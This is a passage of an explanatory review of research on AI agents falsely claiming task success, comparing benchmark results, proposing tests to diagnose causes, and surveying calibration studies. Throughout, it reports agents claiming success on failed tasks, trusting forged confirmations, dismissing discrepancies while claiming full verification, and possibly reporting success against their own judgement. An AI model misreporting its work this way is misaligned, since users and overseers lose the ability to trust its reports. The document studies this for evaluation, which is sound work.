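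In the microwave episode from the first section, models gave opposite reports from the same first image of a closed microwave. Doubao reported "open". Gemini reported "closed" because the door was flush with the front panel, and GPT-5.4 did so because no gap or interior was visible.

Claude Sonnet 4 gave a correct answer that its observations did not support. It wrote that it could not see a microwave in the first image, turned 90 degrees left, and described a blue microwave on a counter. It then moved forward and reported that the door was clearly closed. According to the evaluator's record, the state of the microwave in question was not observable at that point, so the answer earned no credit.

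### Claims in CodeActionBench

Lyu and colleagues tested nine configurations in 75 attempts each. Each configuration combined a model with the program that connects it to the robot. The agents received execution feedback but never the verifier's verdict.

For the three strongest configurations, the published results separate claims on successful attempts from claims on failed ones:

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, the paper's harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
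|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 55 of 75 | 37 of 75 | 34 of 75 |
| Successes recognised | 54 of 55 (98%) | 36 of 37 (97%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| False success claims on failed attempts | 3 of 20 (15%) | 13 of 38 (34%) | 11 of 41 (27%) |
| Admitted failures | 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 of 38 (37%) | 12 of 41 (29%) |
| Failed attempts without a claim | 3 of 20 (15%) | 11 of 38 (29%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
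| Claim precision | 54 of 57 (95%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 30 of 41 (73%) |

GPT-6 Astra was the most successful agent and the most accurate about its failures. The false-success rates alone are weak evidence of a difference, because GPT-6 Astra's interval (about 5% to 36%) overlaps with Claude Opus 5's in the paper's harness (about 21% to 50%). The difference in admitted failures is larger, at 70% for GPT-6 Astra against 37% and 29%.

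Claude Opus 5 has the same precision in both harnesses. When it failed and made a claim, it admitted failure 52% of the time in each harness (14 of 27 attempts and 12 of 23). The harnesses differ mainly in how often the agent made a claim. Every attempt without one ended at a limit on tool calls or simulated time.

The other six configurations succeeded far less often, each in 2 to 15 of its 75 attempts. Lyu and colleagues list how many of each configuration's claims agreed with the verifier, but don't separate true claims of success from correct claims of failure. The number of true success claims can still be worked out for the six combined. Across all nine configurations, 354 attempts ended without a claim, and 345 of those had failed, so nine successes went unreported. Four of the nine were Claude Opus 5's, and the other six configurations had the remaining five. None of the six ever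 claimed failure after succeeding, so they must have correctly claimed success on 53 of their 58 successes.

They also made 47 false success claims, so their combined precision was 53 / 100, or 53%. The five silent successes could belong to any of the six, which gives each one a range:

| Configuration | Successful attempts | False success claims on failed attempts | Claim precision | Attempts without a claim |
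|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 15 | 19 of 60 (32%) | 34–44% | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 9 of 63 (14%) | 44–57% | 54 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 11 | 6 of 64 (9%) | 50–65% | 46 |
| Grok 4.6 | 9 | 5 of 66 (8%) | 44–64% | 55 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 7 of 66 (11%) | 36–56% | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 1 of 73 (1%) | 0–67% | 70 |

Five of these six have a lower false-success rate than GPT-6 Astra, but all of them have much lower precision. Their false-success rates are low because they usually made no claim after failing. Together, they made none on 313 of their 392 failed attempts. When they did make a claim after failing, they falsely claimed success in 47 of 79 cases (59%), compared with 3 of 17 (18%) for GPT-6 Astra.

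Gemini 3.6 Flash claimed success in 37 attempts, and 19 of those claims were false. It was the only one of the six models that sent most of its commands as programs, which uses fewer tool calls, so it had more opportunities to end an attempt itself. With more time, the other five might therefore make more false claims, but they might equally succeed or admit failure.

The configurations also failed in different ways. Lyu and colleagues traced each failure to the earliest stage that the records could confirm. Each of the six weaker configurations had 34 to 51 failed attempts with no confirmed arrival at the place where the agent had to act. The three stronger ones had 8 to 17 each, and more than half of their failures came later, when they lost hold of an object or put it in the wrong position. An agent should notice more easily that it never reached a mug than that it hung the mug slightly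 off the hook. The false-success rates of strong and weak agents therefore cover different kinds of failure, and comparing them may understate how much better the strong agents judge the outcome.

### Why the two benchmarks are not comparable

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a false-success rate of 54% in VIGIL, and GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 15% in CodeActionBench. These results are not evidence of progress between generations of models, because no model appears in both studies and the studies differ in almost every other way.

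An agent in CodeActionBench has more evidence than one in VIGIL. If its gripper closes on nothing, the finger gap and the contact reading can show the miss, while an agent in VIGIL has to notice that the image has not changed. An agent in CodeActionBench also gives up less by looking again.

The tasks differ in how clearly they show their outcome. VIGIL includes clicks that leave no trace in the image and distance thresholds that an agent has to estimate by eye. In CodeActionBench, six of the 491 failed attempts met every condition the researchers tracked except the final state of the gripper, so a success claim on one of those would have been almost right.

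Precision also rises with the success rate, even if an agent's judgement stays the same. In VIGIL, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 98% of its successes and claimed success on 54% of its failures, and its precision was 67%. If it kept those two rates but succeeded in 73% of attempts, as GPT-6 Astra did in CodeActionBench, its precision would be 83%. The higher success rate alone would close more than half of the gap to GPT-6 Astra's precision of 95%.

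GPT-6 Astra's false-success rate also differs by 56 points between CodeActionBench and RUIBench, which is more than the 39-point difference between the two models, so the choice of benchmark can affect the rate more than the choice of model.

An evaluator would have to run old and new models on the same episodes to measure progress between generations. The evaluator could measure the effect of the feedback by running the same models on CodeActionBench with and without the contact and position readings, although agents would also complete fewer tasks without the readings.

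### Other studies and real robots

False success claims also appear in systems that tell the agent whether each action worked. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated robot in a two-room home. The robot had to put three objects on a shelf or swap two objects. The simulator described the scene in text, so the agent didn't have to interpret images, and the agent's tools reported whether each grab or placement had succeeded. Some models still ended failed tasks after wrongly concluding that they had succeeded. An agent might, for example, receive a success message for two objects and overlook the third.

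When the agent in that system ends a task, it writes a report that includes whether it thinks the task succeeded. The system stores the report in a searchable memory, which the agent can consult before a similar task. If the agent reports a failed plan as a success, it could use that plan as a model in later attempts.

*Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a toaster task in which an agent had to load two bread slices and then lower them with the lever. It reported success although the bread had not gone down. The study lists this as a misjudged final state, but most of the agent's failures were unfinished tasks or errors in handling objects. The study also found cases in which the success check was based on a different reading of an ambiguous instruction than the agent's, so some apparent misjudgements may reflect different interpretations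 of the goal.

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several language models on a physical robot in *Claude plays robotics*, a study published by Claude's developer, Anthropic. The models steered a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, by sight. In one task, the robot started with its back to an overturned table, which was about 25 feet (8 m) away and marked with a large blue X. It had to find the table and walk to within a metre of it.

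The most common failure was stopping too far from the table, which also happened in the simulated version of the task. Some older models missed the table to one side and moved further away from it while claiming to get nearer. Every model failed another test, in which the robot had to walk a loop around an office. Sometimes a model wrongly judged that it had turned into a corridor and walked well along it, and then turned again in the wrong place. An agent that wrongly believes one step has succeeded can therefore fail the next step before it makes a final report.

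Berman and colleagues describe these runs as few and informal, and they did not measure how often the models' claims were true. The runs show that models can misjudge progress on a real robot, but they provide no false-success rate to compare with those from VIGIL or CodeActionBench.

The study also includes a simulated test in which the agent tells a robot to turn, then must notice from the next image that the turn fell short and correct it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher on this test than Claude Opus 4.6, although it did worse at finding a way around walls it could not see. The test scores the correction, not a success claim, but an agent that cannot notice an incomplete turn has little basis for reporting that a turn succeeded.

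Simulated results could understate or overstate how accurately agents report success on real robots. A simulator can hide an outcome that would be obvious in a real kitchen, such as whether a toaster is on. It can also leave out things that would confuse an agent. During one of the real runs, Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and drove the robot toward the door until the researchers stopped it. A simulated room without reflections would not have exposed that error.

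The patterns within each benchmark may generalize better than the exact rates. In VIGIL, InternVL remained mostly silent in a second run and after Chen and colleagues removed the prompt's warnings against premature claims. But those checks used the same houses and report format, and they did not include the four closed models. Chen and colleagues note that requiring a report may expose errors that an interface with only a stop command would hide. CodeActionBench's results all come from one type of robot and one fixed scene per task.

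The state questions would be the easiest part of VIGIL to repeat on a real robot, because they require no manipulation. A person could open or close a microwave, place the robot in front of it and compare the robot's report with the door's actual position. Using the same models and prompt would show whether the errors on the simulated questions come from the models or from how the simulator draws objects.

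## Finding out why a claim was unsupported

An agent that reports that a refrigerator is open when its door is shut may have misread the image, or it may not have used the image at all. The remedy depends on the cause. A sharper camera would help an agent that misread the image, but not one that ends every episode by reporting success.

### Five explanations

| Explanation | In the refrigerator example | What it predicts |
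|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the image | It looks at a closed door and judges it to be open | It gives the same wrong answer when asked only about the door, and makes fewer errors when the outcome is easier to see |
| It took the attempt for the result | It clicks on the door and assumes that the door opened | Claims follow an attempt, whatever the next image shows, and news that the attempt failed prevents them |
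| It lost track of what it had done | It has to open the door and take out an egg, and wrongly remembers having taken the egg | False claims are more common on tasks with many steps, and a full record of its actions prevents them |
| It used "success" as the default way to end | It runs out of ideas and reports success to finish | Claims do not depend on the door, and become rarer when there is another way to end |
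| It judged otherwise and said success anyway | It recognises that the door is closed and reports success | Its other answers may contradict the claim, and its claims respond to rewards and penalties |

Some cases fall between these. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of language-model agents on computer tasks, agents in three runs noticed a discrepancy while checking their work. They blamed it on something else, such as a defect in their own test program, and reported that they had verified every requirement. The grader then failed the items they had dismissed. An embodied agent might likewise see a closed door and decide the image is out of date. It would have read the image correctly and reported what it concluded, but the conclusion would be wrong.

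The cause can differ between episodes, so an evaluator should set aside unreadable episodes and format errors, then estimate how many of the remaining false claims each cause accounts for.

### Comparing the claim with progress in the world

VIGIL's evaluator computes a progress score between 0 and 1 at every step. The score combines the task's conditions, such as the distance to the target, the object's state, and whether a click landed on the right object. A score of 0 means none of these conditions has improved since the start.

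Among the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed closely, between 65% and 88% of each model's false success claims came at zero progress. Across all ten, that was about 2,070 of 2,574 false claims, or 81%. Most of the others came at intermediate progress, typically after the agent had covered part of the distance or after a failed interaction. False claims at progress above 0.75 were rare or absent.

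Few of the false claims were therefore near misses, which should have high scores. For example, an agent might stop at 1.6 m when the limit is 1.5 m, or forget only the last of several steps.

The zero-progress claims fit both explanations that Chen and colleagues allow for. The model may have misjudged the state of the task, or it may have reported success as a default way to stop.

An agent can also attempt the task and still make zero progress. If it clicks on the wrong cupboard, or on a refrigerator that is out of reach, its score stays at zero, and it may then assume that the attempt succeeded. The action logs would show which false claims followed an attempt, but the published results don't report those claims separately.

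Attempts to act on something out of reach can explain only some of Claude Sonnet 4's 650 false success claims. Its published average was 0.18 such attempts per episode, so at most about 185 of its 1,000 episodes contained one. At least 465 of the false claims must have come from episodes without one. In those episodes, it may have clicked on the wrong object within reach or walked the wrong way.

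Memory loss also probably doesn't explain most of Claude's false claims. Its episodes lasted 6.8 steps on average, and VIGIL's text record holds 20 turns. Fewer than 300 of its episodes can have run past that limit, and probably far fewer did. Claude could still have lost information that it saw but didn't write down.

An agent that submits a report as its default way to end an episode should do so about as often after failing as after succeeding. Claude Sonnet 4 submitted one in 91.7% of the episodes where the goal was not met and 94.0% of those where it was. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 57.4% and 99.3%, so its decision to report depended on the outcome.

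But an agent that cannot see the outcome would produce the same pattern as Claude, and Claude answered only 62% of VIGIL's state questions correctly when the state was observable. Gemini answered 95% of them correctly, so trouble reading plain images probably doesn't explain its 225 false success claims. It may instead have misjudged distances, chosen the wrong object, or failed to look.

### Checking the justification against the frames

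The next test compares the agent's stated reason with the images it received and the log of its actions. Different reasons point to different explanations:

- **The agent describes something that the image contradicts.** It misread the image or made up the description.
- **It cites only an action, such as "I clicked on the door".** It may have taken the attempt for the result.
- **It cites an action that is missing from the log.** It lost track of what it had done.
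- **It gives no evidence.** It may have reported success by default.
- **It admits that the goal is unmet.** Its claim contradicts its own stated judgement.

VIGIL also lets agents attach a short "thought" to each action, which stays in the text record. An evaluator can check whether an earlier thought contradicts the final report. But agents can write a reason that played no part in the decision, so a contradiction can suggest why the claim was unsupported but can't confirm it.

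An evaluator can also show the agent's images to an observer that took no part in the episode. For 23 of RUIBench's manipulation tasks, Bai and colleagues gave a model in a fresh context only the final frames that the agent had already received. This judge recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

When the model underlying the Codex agent was used as the judge, it identified most of the failures that it had reported as successes when acting as the agent. As the judge, however, it answered a direct question, had no long history to read and had not committed to a plan, and any of these differences could explain its better judgement. The judge's error rate on true claims would also help in interpreting this result, because a judge that always answered "failed" would catch every false claim.

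Some of the failures the judge missed may have been hard for anyone to see. In the T-shirt folding task, for example, a 2 cm misalignment covers only about eight pixels in the head camera's image.

Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without another observation after its last action, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. In these cases, the agent cannot have misread the action's result. It more likely assumed that the action worked, or ended the episode by default. On the physical robot, one of Claude Code's programs placed three dominoes without checking the spacing between them, and the agent then wrongly declared the task complete.

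### Changing one thing and rerunning

Comparing claims with logs and images shows which explanations fit. Rerunning the test with one part changed can show what the claims depend on.

Chen and colleagues reran VIGIL with two kinds of execution feedback. After each action, the agent was told whether it had tried to interact with something too far away and whether something had blocked its path. If agents make false claims because they mistake failed attempts for successes, this feedback should prevent some of those claims.

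The table shows the effect on six of the ten models. W again stands for goals met, and B for goals met and correctly reported.

| Model | Change in W (points) | Change in B (points) | Change in false reports (points) | False reports per 100 failures, without signals | With signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | 58 | 54 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | 62 | 69 |
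| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.3 | +12.1 | −0.1 | 44 | 54 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | 35 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | 76 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | 93 | 65 |

The last two columns show the published rate of false reports divided by the share of episodes with an unmet goal. These figures are slightly too high because some false reports are wrong answers about a visible object, and VIGIL does not count those episodes as unmet goals.

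The signals helped Gemini and the two Qwen models do the tasks more than they helped them judge whether they had succeeded. Gemini made fewer false reports mainly because it failed less often. When it did fail, it reported falsely almost as often as before. The Qwen models made more false reports per failure, probably because they ran out of steps less often and so submitted more reports of every kind.

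Claude Sonnet 4 is the exception, since it met few additional goals but its false reports fell from 69.9% of episodes to 46.9%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a shift from false reports to missing ones. But missing reports rose by only 8.5 points and B by 0.9, which leaves 13.6 points of the fall unaccounted for. Those episodes, about 136 of them, must have ended in a correct admission of failure or after too many malformed actions. B gives no credit for an honest "fail", so Claude's reports may have improved even though B rose by only 0.9 points.

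Claude also took 10.8 steps per episode with the signals, up from 6.8 without them. It may have stopped mistaking failed attempts for successes. Or any message about a problem may have interrupted a habit of ending early. An evaluator could separate these explanations by sending other runs an equally long but irrelevant message, such as a battery reading. If false reports fell just as much, the content of the signals would not explain the drop.

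Repeated clicks can also help explain an unsupported claim. The Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B repeated an identical interaction 3.70 times per episode without the signals and 0.41 times with them. Without them, it had apparently either noticed that something was wrong or forgotten that it had already clicked. GPT-5.4 repeated an interaction 0.01 times per episode. It may have assumed that its clicks worked, or it may have tried something different after a failure.

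**Reporting failed actions.** Bai and colleagues tested the same idea more directly in RUIBench, with an automatic check on whether each grasp or placement had worked. The published percentages, from 60 episodes per condition, convert to these counts:

| Condition | Failed episodes | Failed episodes ending in a completion claim |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| The agent learns which actions failed | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
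| The system also retries failed actions | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

The false-claim rate fell from 87.5% to 75.0%, but the number of false claims did not. The rate is lower in the last row because there were more failures. The check agreed with human labels on 97.3% of grasps but only 80.0% of placements. Still, if the main cause were mistaking single failed actions for successes, reporting those failures should have prevented more than one false claim.

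Feedback about single actions also does not correct an agent that mistakes finishing its plan for finishing the task. Lyu and colleagues found failed attempts in CodeActionBench that contained successfully completed motions.

Bai and colleagues also varied how often Claude Code regained control. When it issued one action at a time, 27 of its 38 failed episodes (71%) ended in a completion claim. When it wrote programs that combined several actions, 19 of 22 failed episodes did (86%). An agent that writes programs may be more likely to assume that every action worked. But Claude Code also succeeded more often with programs, so the remaining failures may have been harder to notice.

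When Chen and colleagues removed the prompt's two warnings against premature success claims, W changed by at most 3.5 points and B by at most 4.8 across the 20 open-weight configurations. InternVL3.5-38B still ran out of steps without reporting in 68.2% of episodes, compared with 66.1% before, so the warnings do not explain its failure to report.

The experiment provides less evidence about false claims. Neither W nor B would change if a model switched from admitting failure to claiming success, and the published results for this variant do not include false-report rates. The reruns also exclude Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4, which had the highest false-report rates of the ten models.

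Removing the warnings also changed scores more in some question families than it did overall. On the state questions, Qwen3-VL-32B's share of correct answers rose from 51.2% to 71.2% without the warnings, while the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B's fell from 47.2% to 20.0%. The objects and starting views were the same in both runs, so some of these two models' wrong answers about visible objects seem to depend on how the model chooses its report, not only on what it can see.

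### Forging a confirmation

VIGIL withholds a true signal of success, but a test can also supply a false one to see whether the agent checks it. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents that operate websites. Its benchmark, BreakingWeb, runs each of 519 tasks twice, once on an unmodified website and once with a change such as a lookalike product or a server error. The instruction, starting data and success criterion stay the same, and the verifier compares the website's stored data before and after the run.

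One group of changes forges a confirmation:

1. The agent submits a change, such as adding a product to a shopping cart.
2. The system blocks the request, so the cart stays empty.
3. The page receives a reply that looks like a success, in some cases with a "Saved" message.
4. The agent can discover the problem by looking at the cart.
5. After a set number of forged replies, requests work normally, so the agent can recover by trying again.

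Six agents that read web pages as text failed 70% of 504 runs with forged confirmations. The failure rate ranged from 62% to 94% depending on the model. The prompt included an instruction to verify that the task was complete before finishing. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response and declared the task finished at its fifth step, without checking the order's status. It completed the same task on the unmodified website.

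Some of these runs would have failed anyway, since the six agents completed only 33% to 72% of all tasks on the unmodified websites. Comparing tasks with only one kind of change gives a better idea of the effect. The pass rate fell by 51.5 percentage points where the only change was silent failures of this kind, and by 4.8 points where it was lookalike items. Yin and colleagues caution that the two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison is not a randomised experiment. In a separate check that used the same tasks with zero to three forged replies, the pass rates of all three agents tested fell as the number of forged replies rose.

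People's pass rate on the first attempt fell by 10.0 points on 140 tasks with all kinds of changes, compared with 17.9 to 27.6 points for the six agents on the full set.

The results suggest that agents often accept a confirmation instead of checking the outcome. In another run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to sell one stock and buy another. This time, the forged replies included a sign that the trades were incomplete, because they listed the orders as "pending". The agent still told the user that it had sold 92 shares, although no sale had taken place. It may have overlooked the status or mistaken an accepted order for a completed sale.

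After excluding runs that fit none of their categories, Yin and colleagues classify 75% of these agents' failures as "belief failures". They use this label when the agent ended the run itself and a required change was missing. An agent that ends runs by default would meet the same rule, so the label doesn't establish that a belief caused the failure.

When a browser agent trusts a forged reply, the reply explains its false claim. Agents in VIGIL make false claims without receiving any confirmation, so the browser study cannot directly explain those claims. An embodied version of the browser test could send the agent a message that the refrigerator has opened while the image still shows a closed door. If the agent reports success but reads the same image correctly without the message, it relied on the message. AsgardBench's prompt includes an instruction to trust such messages, which this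 test would have to leave out.

### Three proposed tests

The tests below are proposals. They all begin by saving the agent's full record just before its final report and making several copies. The evaluator then changes one thing in each copy and asks for the report, so that the episode itself stays fixed. The table lists what each explanation predicts for a failed episode:

| Explanation | Swap the last frame | Ask about the state first | Require a free extra look |
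|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the image | The claim stays the same if the agent cannot tell the two images apart | The agent names the wrong state, then claims success | The claim changes only if the new view is clearer |
| Took the attempt for the result | The claim stays the same | The agent names the right state, then often admits failure | The agent withdraws the claim |
| Lost track of its actions | The claim changes only if the image shows the missing step | The agent is right about what it sees and wrong about what it has done | The agent withdraws the claim if the look shows the missing step |
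| Ended by default | The claim stays the same | The agent names the right state, then may still claim success | The claim stays the same |
| Judged otherwise | The claim may stay the same | The agent contradicts itself, or names a false state to match its claim | The claim may stay the same |

An evaluator can test whether an agent's success claims depend on what it sees by swapping the last frame of its records. For example, a simulator can render the same view with the refrigerator open and closed. If the agent claims success in 90 of 100 copies that end with the door open and 85 of 100 that end with it closed, the image makes little difference to its claims. If the numbers are 90 and 20, most claims depend on the image, and the 20 may be misreadings. The evaluator should use records in which the agent has tried to open the door, so that both images are plausible.

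An agent whose claims don't change between the two images may have ignored the image or been unable to tell them apart. To find out which, the evaluator can show both images to the same model without the history and ask which refrigerator is open. If the model answers correctly, it was able to read the image but did not use that ability in its report.

The evaluator can ask one copy of the agent about the state before it reports, for example "Is the refrigerator open, is it closed, or can't you tell?", and have another copy report without the question. If the first copy reports failure where the second falsely claims success, the agent could judge the outcome but had not done so unprompted. For tasks with several steps, the evaluator can also ask which steps the agent has completed and compare the answer with the log.

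Asking the question after the report would be a weaker test, because the agent may name whatever state fits the claim it just made.

An evaluator can let one copy of the agent take another image without using up a step, and require a second copy to do so. If agents correct their claims after a required image but decline an optional one, the problem is that they do not check. If they still make the claim after clearly seeing the closed door, lack of evidence is not the cause.

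*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) made a similar comparison among agents that produce computer-aided designs, some of which answered in one go while others measured their design before claiming to have finished. The measuring loop cut false completion claims on valid-looking designs from 22 to 5 in 156 runs. It also raised the number of successful runs from 100 to 121, so the agents improved their work as well as their claims. In the proposed test, the agent may look but not act again, so any change in its claims must come from its judgement or from what it chooses to report.

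### What behaviour cannot settle

The last two explanations predict almost the same results, because an agent that ends by default and one that knowingly makes a false claim can both correctly identify the closed door and then report success.

Adding a neutral way to end would help separate them. If an agent can stop without saying anything about the outcome, one that only wants to finish should sometimes do so, while one that expects to gain from a success claim has no reason to. Another test is to announce a penalty for false claims. If the claims then disappear while the answers about the door stay the same, the claims depend on the consequences as well as on what the agent sees. But the penalty might also make a careless agent think harder before it reports.

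Neither test can prove that the agent judged the door to be closed when it made the claim. An agent that consistently hides its judgement would also say the door is open when asked, so it would be indistinguishable from an agent that misread the image. Contradictory answers don't prove it either, because a model may form a view of the door only when asked about it.

Benchmarks for deception face the same limit. In one task from *DecepEval* (2026), an agent has to revoke a login credential and independently confirm that the revocation took effect. A judge model compares the agent's report with the tool results to decide whether the agent falsely claimed completion, and is instructed not to treat a failed tool call as deception in itself. The tool results show what information the agent had, but not what the agent concluded from it.

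An evaluator can report that an agent claimed success despite having a clear image of a closed door, and that it read the same image correctly in a fresh context. The model's internal activations might provide evidence of what the agent judged when it made the claim.

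## What calibration research on language models and language agents suggests

VIGIL and CodeActionBench record whether an agent claimed success, but not how sure it was. Researchers have measured confidence more directly in language models, first for single answers and later for whole tasks in software, customer service and simulated homes described in text. Their results suggest how well calibrated an embodied agent's stated confidence might be.

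### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether a model can estimate the probability that its own answer is true. They call this estimate P(True) and obtain it in three steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as who was the first president of the United States.
2. A second prompt repeats the question with the model's answer and asks whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false.
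3. The researchers read off the probability that the model assigns to "(A)" as the next piece of text.

Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave fairly well-calibrated estimates of whether its answers were correct on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, maths problems and programming when the prompt included 20 solved examples of the same kind. Answers it rated above 50% were correct far more often than its answers in general. Without examples, its estimates were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. The examples improved calibration more than discrimination, so they seem to have taught the model which probabilities to use more than how to spot a wrong answer.

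Models of every size were worse at judging answers from large models than answers from small ones. A large model's mistakes may be more plausible and so harder to detect, even for the model that made them. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them improved its judgments of short answers, but helped less with long ones such as programs.

The 52-billion-parameter model also seemed to avoid choosing "none of the above". When that phrase replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions, accuracy and calibration fell. An embodied agent might similarly avoid a "cannot tell" status, so an evaluator who offers one should check that agents use it on unreadable episodes.

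Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. The predictor separated known from unknown trivia well, with an AUROC of 0.86. On story completion, which it had not been trained on, its AUROC was only 0.61, and it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Adding story completion and two other tasks to the training raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.85. A confidence estimate that works on one kind of task may fail on another.

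### Human feedback and verbal confidence

Most of those results come from models trained only to predict text. Developers usually train a model further with human feedback, which rewards the responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues ran a quick test on a model trained this way, and its probabilities looked badly calibrated. This didn't surprise them, because such training pushes a model towards the responses that earn the most reward.

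Temperature scaling fixed most of the model's miscalibration on three sets of questions. Kadavath and colleagues divided the model's raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities. With two possible answers, this turns a probability of 98% into 83% and leaves 50% unchanged. The model had mostly been overconfident, but it still gave higher probabilities to answers that were more likely to be right. They caution that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that this correction cannot repair.

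Evaluators often can't apply it anyway, because many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities behind their text. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives this as a reason to ask the model to write its confidence as a number, called verbal confidence. Training that rewards confident-sounding responses could inflate this number too, because it is part of the response.

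More recent models are still overconfident. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They switched off the models' extended reasoning so that no model could solve the task before stating a probability. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

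Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, except within the Claude family. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration usually improved with size, but they read probabilities from the model directly and often gave it examples, so the two studies measured different things and don't contradict each other. Based on these two studies, an evaluator has no reason to assume that a more capable model states better-calibrated probabilities.

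Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from their own successes and failures. They offered each model nine tasks in a row, and the model gained $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half, and told it the outcome of each one it accepted. Every model kept predicting a success rate above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still learned to accept only about half the tasks, which raised its profit. GPT-4.1 changed its behavior very little and roughly broke even.

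These results suggest that giving an embodied agent its record when it faces a closed drawer may improve its decisions without fully correcting the probabilities it states.

### Why a task is harder to judge than an answer

A task involves many steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the result. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of working, and the agent never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing the task is:

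0.95¹⁰ = 60%

An agent could be perfectly calibrated about each step and still be badly overconfident about the whole task. If a task required ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing it would be about 60%. An agent that reported its 95% confidence in the last step as its confidence in the whole task would be about 35 points too high. Real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so their actual success rate may be higher than this calculation suggests.

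The agent also judges work it planned and carried out itself. If it misread "put the mug in the sink" as "put the mug beside the sink", it may check the result against the same misreading and find nothing wrong.

Finally, whether an action succeeded depends on the state of the world. A model can assess an answer about the first president using what it learned in training, but it cannot tell whether a refrigerator is open by rereading its own report. Agents without bodies face this problem too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer a refund has gone through when the database contains no record of it. The agent would have to query the database to find the error.

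### Coding agents that predict their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that usually require changes to several files. One copy of a model attempted each task. A second copy, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the probability of success before, during and after the attempt.

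| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after, when told to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
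| Brier score after the attempt | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

All three models predicted at least twice as many successes as they achieved. Answering 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25, better than any model's score before or after the attempt, with or without the search for bugs.

Seeing the finished work didn't help the models tell successes from failures. Their AUROC was slightly higher before the attempt than after it, though with only 100 tasks this could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts from the task's difficulty. In one case, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success before the attempt because the agent would have to know an exact setting name in the Chromium browser. After seeing a tidy solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

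Telling the estimator to search for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but for different reasons in different models. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on successes and 12 points on failures, so the instruction made it more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini 3 Pro by 5 and 18. Those two models may have found real bugs, although the difference between successes and failures is not statistically significant for either model.

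Statistically correcting GPT-5.2-Codex's original estimates reduced their expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But the correction left the AUROC at 0.58, so the estimates would still do little to help a user choose which solutions to trust.

Models might be overconfident because they favour their own work, so the researchers also had GPT and Gemini judge each other's solutions on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own solutions a mean confidence of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models were overconfident whether they judged their own solutions or the other's, so favouritism cannot be the main cause.

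The evidence on how an agent's confidence changes during a task is contradictory. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's mean estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters. The estimate fell about as much on successes as on failures, so the drop did little to distinguish them. The same model then gave finished solutions an average 61% chance of success.

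Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend when they asked models for an estimate after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the first step, and reasoning models had no advantage.

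The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also measured confidence differently. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy of the agent to look for signs of confusion. An evaluator comparing an embodied agent's confidence across steps should therefore put the same question to the same respondent each time.

### Household tasks described in text

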